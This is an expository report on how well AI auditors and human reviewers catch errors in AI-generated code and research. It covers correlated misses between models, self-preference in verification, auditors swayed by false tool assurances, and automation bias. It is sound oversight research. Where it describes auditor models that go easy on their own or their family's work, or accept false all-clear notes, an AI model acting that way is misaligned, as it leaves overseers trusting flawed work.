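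Ranking findings limits how many a person has to check without discarding any. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, had agents review 1,000 changes to open-source software and list their findings in order of severity. Each change had introduced a bug that people later found. The best agent, using Claude Opus 5, listed that bug among its first five comments in 71.9% of cases. An agent using Claude Opus 4.6, a model from a few months earlier, did so in 47.7%.

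A developer who reads five comments per change therefore misses about 28% of the known bugs, although some of them may appear further down the list. The share is 36% for bugs that the original human reviewers had overlooked and 20% for those they had caught, so ranking is less effective for the bugs that most need a second reader. The 71.9% measures only recall, because the study did not check how many of the other comments were wrong.

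In the laboratory with 348 flags, a person with 40 hours could check 80 of them. A random sample of 80 would include about 18 of the 78 flaws that the auditor had found. A good ranking would put more of the 78 among the first 80. The person could spend a few of the 40 hours on lower-ranked flags to check whether any serious errors were ranked too low.

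## Do auditors miss the same errors as the models that wrote the code?

An auditor is useful only if it catches errors that the research agent missed. The two may run on the same model, or on models trained on much the same data. The auditor may then approve the very mistakes that the agent tends to make.

Whether an auditor misses the same errors as the model that wrote the code depends on the kind of mistake. A model sometimes fails to apply a rule it can otherwise apply, and the same model can catch this kind of slip on a fresh reading. The denominator bug in VeriLoop's collection seems to have been such a slip, since Claude Haiku wrote the faulty script and also blocked it in every reading for Yang and colleagues.

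Errors that come from a gap in the model's knowledge are harder to catch. Zietsman (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to review a program that calculates how much reserve fuel an aircraft must carry. The program swapped the reserve times for jet and piston aircraft. In all five reviews, Claude stated the swapped times as the official rule and approved the code. A research agent with the same false belief would make this error in its own code and approve it on review.

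### How much a second auditor adds

Suppose two auditors each miss 30% of flaws. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. If their misses are correlated, the share is higher:

share missed by both = *m*₁ × *m*₂ + *ρ* × √(*m*₁ × (1 − *m*₁) × *m*₂ × (1 − *m*₂))

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the shares of errors that each auditor misses, and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses. If each auditor misses 30%, the formula gives 0.09 + 0.21 × *ρ*.

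| Correlation | Flaws that both miss | Extra flaws the second auditor catches, per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 21 |
| 0.3 | 15.3% | 14.7 |
| 0.5 | 19.5% | 10.5 |
| 1 | 30% | 0 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the second auditor is worth half as much as an independent one, although its own recall is still 70%.

Repeated readings by one model are strongly correlated. CrossAudit's usual auditor flagged 10.7% of defective programs in a single reading. If readings were independent, eight of them would together flag 1 − (1 − 0.107)⁸, or about 60%. Dong found that eight readings together flagged only 30.0%, because the auditor kept flagging many of the same programs.

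Correlated misses alone do not prove that a model has a blind spot. Some flaws are hard for any reader to find, and others are not visible in the material the auditor receives, so even two auditors with nothing in common would miss them together. Changing the model can reduce the correlation caused by shared training, but not the correlation caused by hard-to-find flaws or missing information.

### Different companies, same wrong answers

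Models from different companies often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models, mostly to multiple-choice questions. In one collection, with 71 models and three wrong options per question, two models that both erred chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random. In a larger collection, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

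Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so people who answer wrongly would probably also choose the same wrong option more often than chance. Shared errors still matter because an auditor often checks a result by working it out again, and if it reaches the same wrong answer, it confirms the error. Kim and colleagues saw this when they used one model's answers to grade other models. The grader marked shared mistakes as correct and so overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company.

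Coming from the same company explains only a small part of the agreement between models. After controlling for accuracy and other traits, agreement was higher for models from the same company by 2.2 percentage points in the first collection and 6.6 in the second. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Requiring an auditor model from another company therefore removes some of the correlation, but probably not most of it. The exact figures may not apply to research code, which can be wrong in far more than three ways.

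### Song's study of a second model

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested whether different models find different errors in the same work. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten scripts for talks, then planted five errors in each, including a false fact and an internal contradiction. Claude and three models from other companies reviewed the 30 pieces under ten set-ups, in 900 sessions.

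Replacing Claude with another model did not consistently improve results. GPT-5.4 had the highest F1 score, at 0.32, compared with 0.29 for Claude in a new session and 0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model. The gap between GPT-5.4 and Claude could be due to chance. Claude did slightly better on code (0.41 to 0.37), while GPT-5.4 did much better on tutorials (0.42 to 0.25).

The models found partly different errors. Song measured the overlap between two reviews as the number of errors both found divided by the number at least one found. The overlap was 52.2% between two new sessions with Claude, 46.1% between Claude and GPT-5.4, and 36.5% between Claude and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some of this difference may come from how many errors each model found, because a reviewer that finds few errors necessarily has less overlap with one that finds many.

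Combining two reviews gives a better idea of the practical benefit. The second pair of rows in the table leaves out one piece of work for which a GPT-5.4 session failed.

| Two reviews by | Planted errors found |
|---|---|
| Claude and Claude | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| Claude and GPT-5.4 | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 | 76 of 145 (52.4%) |
| Claude and GPT-5.4, same 29 pieces | 82 of 145 (56.6%) |

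The 42.7% includes a second review by Claude, so a second reading alone does not explain the gain of 14 percentage points, which is also too large to attribute to chance. But a single review by GPT-5.4 found 64 errors, as many as two reviews by Claude, so part of the gain comes from adding a better reviewer. The mixed pair gained only 4.1 points over two reviews by GPT-5.4, which could be due to chance.

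The formula for joint misses gives a rough measure of how independent the two models' misses were. In the sessions that produced the 56.7% figure, Claude found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 in common. If their misses had been independent, the two together would have found about 64% of the errors. They found 56.7%, which implies a correlation of about 0.3 between their misses.

These figures are uncertain. Claude found 56, 37 and 29 errors in three rounds of reviews, and the main comparison uses the best round. A program matched findings to the planted errors partly by comparing keywords in Korean, but 20 of the 30 Claude reviews in that round were in English, so it may have missed some correct findings. It also accepted a finding at the right line even if the finding described the wrong problem. The table counts only errors found, but about 70% of each model's findings matched no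 planted error, so a second reviewer also adds many findings that someone has to check.

The study also leaves largely untested whether a model overlooks mistakes it made unintentionally, although it does show how much reviewers differ from each other. Claude planted the errors deliberately, so they probably don't include mistakes that it can't recognise.

Reviewer models from other companies have their own gaps in knowledge. Song attributed 9.4% of their false alarms to the models' training. In most of these cases, the reviewer wrongly claimed that a tool or feature did not exist.

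### A different model or a better one?

A proper test of whether auditors miss the same errors as the models that wrote the code needs errors that models made naturally, and each model must review both its own code and another model's. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test with Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Each model wrote programs for 116 recent contest problems. A reviewer then read the problem and the draft, without running any code, and returned a final version. Hidden tests checked whether each draft and final version was correct.

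| Writer | Reviewer | Faulty drafts repaired | Correct drafts broken | Correct after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | 84.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | 89.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | 91.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | 82.8% |

The reviewer's ability explains the results more simply than shared blind spots do. Claude was the better programmer, with 91.4% of its drafts correct before review compared with 71.6% of GPT-5.5's, and it did at least as well as GPT-5.5 when reviewing either set of drafts. GPT-5.5 repaired nearly two thirds of its own mistakes, though it should have had great difficulty with them if shared blind spots were the main obstacle. It should also have been better than Claude at repairing Claude's mistakes, but each model repaired three.

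Ten faulty drafts from Claude are too few to rule out an advantage from having a different model review them. Xiang and colleagues also note that their design cannot fully separate the effect of who reviews from the difference in ability between the models. GPT-5.5 spent less than half as long on each draft, so it may have left more slips that any second reading would catch.

CrossAudit's results at first seem to support the case for another company's model. On short programs that Claude Haiku 4.5 had written, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra caught 26.4 percentage points more of the defective ones than Claude Sonnet 4.6 did. But the two auditors differed in more than their relation to the author:

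- **Strictness.** Terra also blocked more of the correct programs, and Sonnet had the higher recall once advisory findings counted.
- **Sampling.** Repeated reading helped Terra much more than Sonnet, whose answers barely varied. After one reading, the gap was only 10.1 points.
- **Model.** Terra and Sonnet are different models, and either could be the better auditor regardless of who wrote the code.

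The study of scientific code removed the difference in sampling. Claude Haiku audited its own code, with normal variation between readings. When the task named only the single step, Haiku flagged 25.9% of the defective steps and 18.0% of the correct ones, so it hardly told them apart. Terra flagged 72.8% of the defective steps and 36.0% of the correct ones. Dong did not test either auditor on code by an OpenAI model, so Haiku may have been a poor judge of its own code in particular, or of scientific code in general. Dong therefore does not present these contrasts as evidence that models favour their own work.

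### Do models go easy on themselves?

Evidence from other tasks suggests that they do, at least to some extent. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) studied 37 models on nine sets of problems in mathematics, logic and general knowledge. Models judged their own answers, those of other models in the same family and those of unrelated models.

Lu and colleagues measured how much accuracy rises when only the answers that a checker model accepts are kept. If 60% of all answers are correct, but 75% of the accepted ones are, the gain is 15 percentage points. Gains were largest when the checker came from a different family than the model that wrote the answers, and smallest when a model checked its own answers. Models that were better at solving the problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family.

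Another possible reason, besides favouritism, is that many recent models already check their work while solving a problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of answers from the Qwen3 family, but in only 1–2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. A Qwen3 model has probably already checked its answer once and missed any error left in it, so a second check by the same model can add little.

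Some errors are also harder to find, whichever model is checking. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test on difficult mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught a smaller share of errors in its own answers than in those of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's answers, so Gemini's result may not reflect leniency towards itself. A test of self-preference therefore needs an unrelated model to check the same work, to show how hard the errors are to find.

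### Eight cases counted as 24

Small studies of second reviews can easily make a gain look more certain than it is. Kwon (2026) withdrew a result for this reason in *We Fixed the Scorer First*. The study compared versions of a review system on eight pieces of code, each with a planted defect, and ran every version three times on each piece. The version with one review pass found the defect in 14 of 24 runs, and the version with two passes found it in 22. A standard test gave a *p*-value of 0.017, meaning that if the versions were equally good, a difference at least this large would occur by chance 1.7% of the time.

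That calculation treats the 24 runs as independent, which they were not. Across all four versions that Kwon compared, the three runs on a given piece of code usually agreed, either all finding the defect or all missing it. There were really only eight cases to compare. The version with two passes did better in five and equally well in three. If neither version were better, each of the five could have gone either way with equal probability, so the chance that all five would point in the same direction is

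2 × (½)⁵ = 0.0625

This is above the usual threshold of 0.05, and getting below it would have required six cases in the same direction. More runs on the same eight pieces of code would not have solved the problem. Kwon estimates that 12 to 25 cases would be needed.

Kwon also tested whether the second pass improves when it is given a list of findings from a different model family. The system found the defect in 18 of 24 runs with the list and 22 of 24 without it, a difference that could be chance. Two versions with identical first-pass instructions differed by a similar amount in that pass, finding the defect in 15 and 20 of 24 runs. A gain of a few cases in a study of this size is therefore weak evidence that a second model helps.

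### Keeping the author's account out

An auditor may also lose independence if it reads the conversation in which the agent planned and defended its method, because it may accept the same reasoning. Starting a new session is easy, but its measured benefit is small. In Song's study, Claude scored 0.29 in a new session and 0.27 in the conversation that had produced the work, a difference that could be chance. A second review within the same conversation scored only 0.22, significantly below the new session, so telling the agent to check again is a poor substitute for an audit.

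VeriLoop also withholds the agent's summary of its work, although adding the summary did not change either Claude model's majority verdict on any of VeriLoop's 16 projects. A planned test with OpenAI's Codex stopped after 5 of 48 readings because Yang and colleagues reached their usage limit.

Sixteen projects are too few to show that summaries are harmless. Only seven were defective, and Haiku caught all seven under both conditions. If a summary had a 20% chance of hiding each flaw, Haiku would still catch all seven about one time in five. Five of the flaws were planted ones that every model found easily, so a summary had little chance of hiding them. Withholding the summary is still sensible and has almost no downside, as long as the auditor receives the stated method and the report's claims, which it has to compare with the code.

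### Trusting a tool's all-clear

Auditors can also adopt errors from the tools meant to help them. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) studied this with 916 pairs of C and C++ functions, each consisting of a function with a security flaw and its repaired version. The auditing model received notes from a code analysis program. Some notes were true, while others falsely stated that a missing safety check was present or that an existing check was missing.

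The study covered eleven model configurations from four companies and 16,572 audits. False assurances lowered the share of flaws the models detected by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same operations. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy, because the models tended to look for the supposedly missing check and find it. They were much less likely to question an assurance that nothing was wrong.

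This matters for systems that run deterministic checks first and show the results to a model. In the bird project, a simple check might compare file names and report that the training and test sets do not overlap. That would be true of the names, since every noisy copy has a new one, but an auditor might conclude that there is no leak. It is safer to tell the auditor exactly what the check compared.

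Telling the models to be sceptical did not reliably help. Liu and Gao had more success when the model first checked each note against the code in a separate request and then received a list of the notes it had refuted. When the assurances were false, this raised one model's accuracy by 12 points on 300 new pairs. The gain for a second model was about half as large and could be due to chance.

### Another company or an outside standard?

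CrossAudit requires the auditor to be a different company's model, on the premise that a model has an interest in approving work by its own company's models. *The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues that agents can replace human code reviewers, acknowledges that a model family may miss the same errors when it reviews code as when it writes it. It recommends using several independent reviewers, potentially on different models, and approving the code only if they all agree. Under that rule, a false alarm from any reviewer blocks the code, so adding reviewers makes it more likely that correct code is rejected.

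Zietsman considers an outside standard more important. Without one, a reviewer can check the code only against itself and the model's existing assumptions, not against what the program is supposed to do. Zietsman recommends executable specifications, which are computer-testable examples of required behaviour. One might state that a jet needs 30 minutes of reserve fuel and a piston aircraft 45. A test would then reject code that swapped these values, regardless of any model's output.

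Zietsman compared four reviewers on five short programs, including the one for fuel reserves. Each program broke a specialised rule that the code did not state. The table shows how many times each reviewer found the error in five readings.

| Program | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | OpenAI Codex | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft fuel reserves | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Start of the trading day for gas | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
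| Order of medical diagnosis codes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ship identification numbers | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Electricity bills | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

These results are mixed. Gemini caught the fuel error that the other three missed, so adding another company's model can help. None of the four applied the rule about diagnosis codes, and a fifth model might not have helped. Amazon Q ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 but missed errors that Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught, so even closely related models can miss different errors.

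The executable specifications caught all five errors, but Zietsman had written them for these errors, so the result does not show how well ordinary specifications would do. In an earlier experiment, Claude, without any specification, caught five textbook mistakes, such as a wrong leap-year rule, in every reading.

CrossAudit also shows that adding models has limits. Dong eventually collected 40 readings of the 110 defective programs from five models made by two companies. The models missed 32 of the programs in every reading. Two models judged that the task descriptions for 25 of those 32 did not determine the result the hidden test expected. If they are right, a clearer description would have helped more with those 25 programs than another reviewer.

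Outside evidence is therefore the better first choice for any requirement that someone can state or test. The repaired bird project scores 84.6% no matter which company's model reruns it. A second model is still worthwhile for errors that nobody anticipated, but it is better chosen by its measured recall and false-positive rate than by which company made it.

An outside standard also has to come from a source other than the model that wrote the code. If the research agent writes the specification for its own code, the same false belief can enter both, and the code will pass the test. Zietsman cites a 2025 study in which tests written by language models reproduced the models' own patterns of error, while people's mistakes were much more varied. For a rule like the one on fuel reserves, someone should copy the values from the official document instead of asking the model that wrote the program.

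## Do people judge better with an audit report in hand?

In many systems, the auditor's findings go to a person, who decides whether to trust the research. That person may rely on the machine without checking its output, a tendency called automation bias. Liu and Gao's review of earlier work describes two kinds of error that result: errors of commission, in which the person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which the person misses a problem that the machine did not point out.

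In the bird project, a biologist who accepted the false alarm about test_loader would make an error of commission and might tell the agent to rewrite correct code. Suppose the agent had also trained the comparison program for only half as long as the program with noise, and the auditor had missed this. A biologist who checked only the three findings would make an error of omission by missing it too.

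A missed flaw is a sign of overreliance only if the person would have found it without the audit report. To measure overreliance, experimenters need a comparison group that works without the report, or a record of what each person thought before reading it. The number of errors people find with the report measures their performance, which can improve even while they accept some false alarms.

### How often people follow wrong advice

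The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds evidence of automation bias in several kinds of AI-assisted work, including medical diagnosis. The size of the effect appears to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the outcome. In one experiment it cites, with 2,784 participants, people corrected fewer wrong AI suggestions when a correction took extra effort, and those with a more favourable view of AI also corrected fewer.

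*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) describes that experiment in full. Online workers saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a value that an AI had supposedly extracted, and the workers had to decide whether it was right. The researchers had written the values themselves, so they knew which were wrong. In half the conditions, workers who rejected a value had to enter the correct one.

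This requirement led workers to accept more of the wrong suggestions but also to reject fewer of the correct ones. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, but the difference disappeared in an analysis that adjusted for age, attitudes and other traits. The extra work apparently made people more inclined to accept any suggestion. If an audit form requires a written reason for dismissing a finding but not for accepting one, readers will probably accept more false alarms and dismiss fewer real errors.

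The type of error made a much larger difference. Workers caught 82% of the suggestions with a wrong digit, but only 31% of those that broke a task rule, such as the rule that a value must cover the whole company. Trust in the AI may not be why they missed so many. Everyone in the experiment saw suggestions, so the results don't show how many of these errors people would have made by themselves.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) avoids this problem by recording a judgement before the advice. Medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. In 67 of 560 assessments, they followed the AI's advice and moved their estimate across a 25% threshold. This corrected a mistake in 29 cases and reversed a correct judgement in 38, so by this measure the advice did slightly more harm than good. The 38 reversals are about 7% of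 all assessments, but they must be a larger share of those where the advice was wrong. Time pressure did not make reversals more common, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger.

Training and experience probably help people resist wrong AI advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US Military Academy followed wrong AI advice on easy identification tasks 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the general public. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. The participants in all four were experts working on tasks from their own field, while five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the result. Figures from online workers may therefore overstate how readily a scientist would accept a wrong finding. However, a scientist who delegated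 a project to an agent may know the project's code much less well than a pathologist knows tissue samples.

### Eight reviewers and 36 planted errors

Queen and colleagues tested whether an audit agent helps people find errors in AI-generated research. They took a machine-written paper about one of DiscoveryAgent's protein projects, and language models proposed 75 false statements to insert. The researchers removed duplicates and statements that were too easy or too hard to find in the time available, which left 36.

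Eight people each had one self-timed hour to review the paper. Queen and colleagues randomly assigned four of them to work with only the paper and the code. They could search for keywords but not use AI tools. The other four also received DiscoveryAgent's checkpoints and an audit agent that answered questions about the project.

| | Paper and code | Audit agent and checkpoints as well |
|---|---|---|
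| Findings per person | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Planted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.50 |
| Findings that match a planted error | 1 of 21 (4.8%) | 14 of 33 (42.4%) |

The paper describes the advantage as both fourteenfold and ninefold. People with the audit agent found an average of 3.50 planted errors each, fourteen times the 0.25 found by those without it. The share of their findings that matched a planted error was about nine times as high (42.4% compared with 4.8%). The second ratio is smaller because they also reported more findings in total (33 compared with 21).

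Both ratios depend on a single success in the group without AI. If those four people had found two planted errors instead of one, the ratios would have been seven and about four and a half. The absolute numbers are more informative. People reading by hand for an hour found almost none of the errors, and even those with an audit agent found fewer than one in ten. The same kind of auditor had identified nearly all the false claims in Queen and colleagues' other experiment, but there it had a list of 50 claims to check, whereas here people had to decide what to ask.

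The design cannot show why the second group did better, because its members had both an AI tool and a fuller record. Some planted errors may have contradicted only the agent's logs, which the first group did not have. An ordinary coding agent with access to the paper and code might have helped just as much. Separating these explanations would require at least two more groups, one with a general AI tool but no checkpoints and one with checkpoints but no AI.

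The study also does not show how often people accepted false alarms. Of the 33 findings from the second group, 19 matched no planted error. Queen and colleagues did not score these for correctness, so some may be genuine errors in the paper and others may be mistakes by the audit agent that a participant passed on. In one case they describe, a participant pointed to a figure to dispute a supposed statistical inconsistency, and the agent withdrew the claim.

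### Checking published results with ChatGPT

A much larger study had a less favourable result. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams at seven events in 2024. Each team received a published social-science article with its data and code, and had seven hours to reproduce selected results, look for coding errors and propose further tests of the article's conclusions.

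Thirty-three teams worked without AI, 35 could use ChatGPT as they liked, and the remaining 35 had to let ChatGPT lead. Members of this last group were not supposed to read the article, data or code themselves, and could run only code that ChatGPT gave them.

| | Without AI | Assisted by ChatGPT | Led by ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Average minutes to reproduction | 82 | 93 | 180 |
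| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

The teams without AI found more than twice as many major errors (those that could affect the article's claims) as the assisted teams. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.006 after adjusting for the event, the team's experience and similar factors), but the differences in minor errors could be.

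The teams used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so the 37% is badly out of date. In the more recent study by Alizadeh and colleagues, Claude Code reproduced nearly all of the social-science results without a team of researchers. Old models are a less convincing explanation for why the assisted teams found fewer major errors, because those teams could ignore ChatGPT and read the code themselves.

Overreliance is one possible explanation. The assisted teams may have stopped looking once ChatGPT found nothing more, or may have spent time writing prompts while the other teams were reading. Some evidence fits overreliance poorly. Assisted teams that used ChatGPT more tended to find more errors than those that used it less, although the groups were small and the difference could be due to chance. The assisted teams also reported no more false errors than the teams without AI. The choice of article or software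 may also matter. At each event, teams working in the statistics program Stata had a different article from those working in R, and the Stata teams without AI found significantly more major errors than any other group.

Brodeur and colleagues compared each team's findings with a list of known errors. The 103 teams missed 85% of these errors on average. An auditor does not have to be very good to find an error that a team of researchers has missed, but someone still has to recognise that the finding is right.

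### Developers who start from a model's review

A model's review can change where people look in the code. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, recorded 29 developers during 72 reviews of small programs. The researchers had planted 48 problems in the programs, from duplicated code to faulty logic. In a third of the reviews, the developer started from scratch. In another third, the developer received a review by GPT-4 and could keep, change or delete its comments. In the last third, the developer received a review that named every planted problem. The researchers had written this review but told the developers that it was automatic.

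| | From scratch | GPT-4's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted problems in the final review | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | Usually 100% |
| Problems of any kind per review | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Different lines that developers commented on | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Average minutes per review | 42 | 56 | 57 |

On average, developers kept 89% of the problems that GPT-4 reported, and they mostly commented on the lines it had flagged. They reported more problems in total, but the extra ones were mostly minor. GPT-4 missed some serious faults, such as a function that should have converted numbers to base 16 but used base 8.

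GPT-4's reviews covered an average of 42% of the planted problems. If developers had then found half of the rest, as they did when working from scratch, their final reviews would have covered about 71% (42% plus half of 58%). The actual median was 50%. The comparison is rough because the problems GPT-4 missed were probably also harder for people to find, but it suggests that developers searched less thoroughly when they started from a review, which is how errors of omission arise.

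The model's review saved no time, because developers had to read each comment and check it against the code. The differences in time could be due to chance, but even the complete review showed no sign of saving time. The model's review also had no clear effect on the developers' confidence in their work.

Current agents find many more bugs than GPT-4 did, and people who start from their reviews will probably find more too, as people given the complete review did. But readers may be especially likely to miss the bugs that the agent misses. In Yang and colleagues' study of software changes, agents scored up to 25.5 percentage points lower on a company's private code than on open-source projects. Finding many of the bugs in the private code required knowledge of the wider project, which a reader who looks only at the flagged lines also lacks. Yang and colleagues also cite an industrial study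 of 4,335 code changes, in which developers acted on many automated comments but took longer on average to finish a change.

### Performance is easier to measure than overreliance

None of these studies measured overreliance on audits of AI research. The only one about AI research, by Queen and colleagues, counted how many planted errors people found. The studies that come closer to measuring overreliance are about other kinds of work.

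| Study | Wrong advice accepted | Problems missed because of the advice |
|---|---|---|
| *Stuck on Suggestions* | Measured against each expert's first judgement | Not measured |
| *What is Human in Judgment?* | Measured on easy tasks | Not measured |
| Beck and colleagues | Counted, but with no group that worked without suggestions | Not measured |
| Tufano and colleagues | Not measured, because nobody established which of GPT-4's comments were wrong | Indirect evidence from where developers looked |
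| Brodeur and colleagues | False errors counted, but not traced to ChatGPT's advice | Performance only |
| Queen and colleagues | Not measured | Performance only |

A direct test would give three groups the same research project. The first group would get no audit report, the second would get an accurate one, and the third would get the same report with a correct finding removed and a false one added. The share of the third group that accepts the false finding would measure errors of commission. If fewer people in the third group than in the first find the flaw missing from the altered report, the difference would measure errors of omission.

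### Judging before opening the report

A reader can examine the project and write down a verdict before opening the audit report. Liu and Gao cite research in which asking people to decide before they saw an AI's recommendation reduced overreliance. Tufano and colleagues likewise recommend using a model's review only as a further check after a manual review, and they accept that this will not save time.

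This order should mainly prevent errors of omission, because the reader searches before the report can direct attention to particular lines. It protects less against wrong findings in the report. The experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* all judged first and still gave up 38 correct judgements.

In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), developers at a Swedish company tried two versions of a review tool, one that showed the model's review at the start and one that answered questions on request. They generally preferred the first, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was.

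Reading everything first is also impractical for a large project. As a compromise, a reviewer can list the mistakes that would overturn the main result and check one or two of them before opening the report. For the bird project, a biologist might list "test recordings in the training set" and "unequal training of the two programs". Checking the second would have exposed the flaw that the auditor missed.

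### Evidence that takes a minute to check

People do not necessarily become more careful when an auditor explains its findings. According to the research that Liu and Gao review, explanations can increase overreliance on AI, but can reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. Beck and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Workers caught most errors they could see by comparing two numbers, but missed most of those that required applying a rule.

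An audit report should therefore give evidence the reader can compare directly. For the leak in the bird project, naming one test recording and its noisy copy in the training set would be more useful than a paragraph about data leakage. The evidence also has to settle the question. The false alarm about test_loader came with a line number anyone could look up in seconds, but the variable's name was misleading. A list of the files in test_loader would have shown the finding was wrong.

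This measure protects people from false alarms and reduces the time they spend on them. It doesn't help with flaws the auditor missed, because there is no finding to check.

### Stating what the auditor did not examine

Readers of an audit report that lists three findings may assume that everything else is sound. The auditor could also state that it read all the scripts and three logs but did not open the audio files or rerun the training. A program can compile much of this statement from the record of files the auditor opened, which is more reliable than the auditor's own account.

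The evidence for this measure is indirect and mixed. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall but Increases False Negatives* (2025) studied clinicians with an AI that can withhold its prediction instead of giving an unreliable one. Withholding predictions reduced the harm from automation bias overall but increased missed cases. Readers of an audit might similarly take "not examined" to mean "probably fine". The list will be more useful if each entry names someone who must check that part, or if the group treats any claim that depends on it as unconfirmed.

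### Testing the readers

A laboratory can also test how much its own people rely on the auditor by adding a false finding to some audit reports and removing a correct one from others, as in the three-group experiment. Someone who knows about the changes must restore the original reports before the laboratory makes a decision.

Seeing errors is unlikely to make people more careful by itself. Beck and colleagues started some workers with three wrong suggestions and others with three correct ones, and found no meaningful difference in how they handled the next seven suggestions. The workers received no feedback, however, so telling readers which test errors they missed might work better. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests helping people form accurate expectations of how a system performs, and giving readers the auditor's measured recall and false-positive rate would help with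 this. Paying people for accuracy may be less effective. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers made no meaningful difference in Beck and colleagues' experiment, although it was only £0.75.

Test errors are more clearly useful as a measurement, provided there are enough of them. If readers accept 6 of 20 false findings, the estimated acceptance rate is 30%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 12% to 54%. A small group would have to combine results from several readers and projects to get enough. Each test also takes time that readers could spend on real findings, so it makes sense to test mainly the kinds of error that would change a conclusion.
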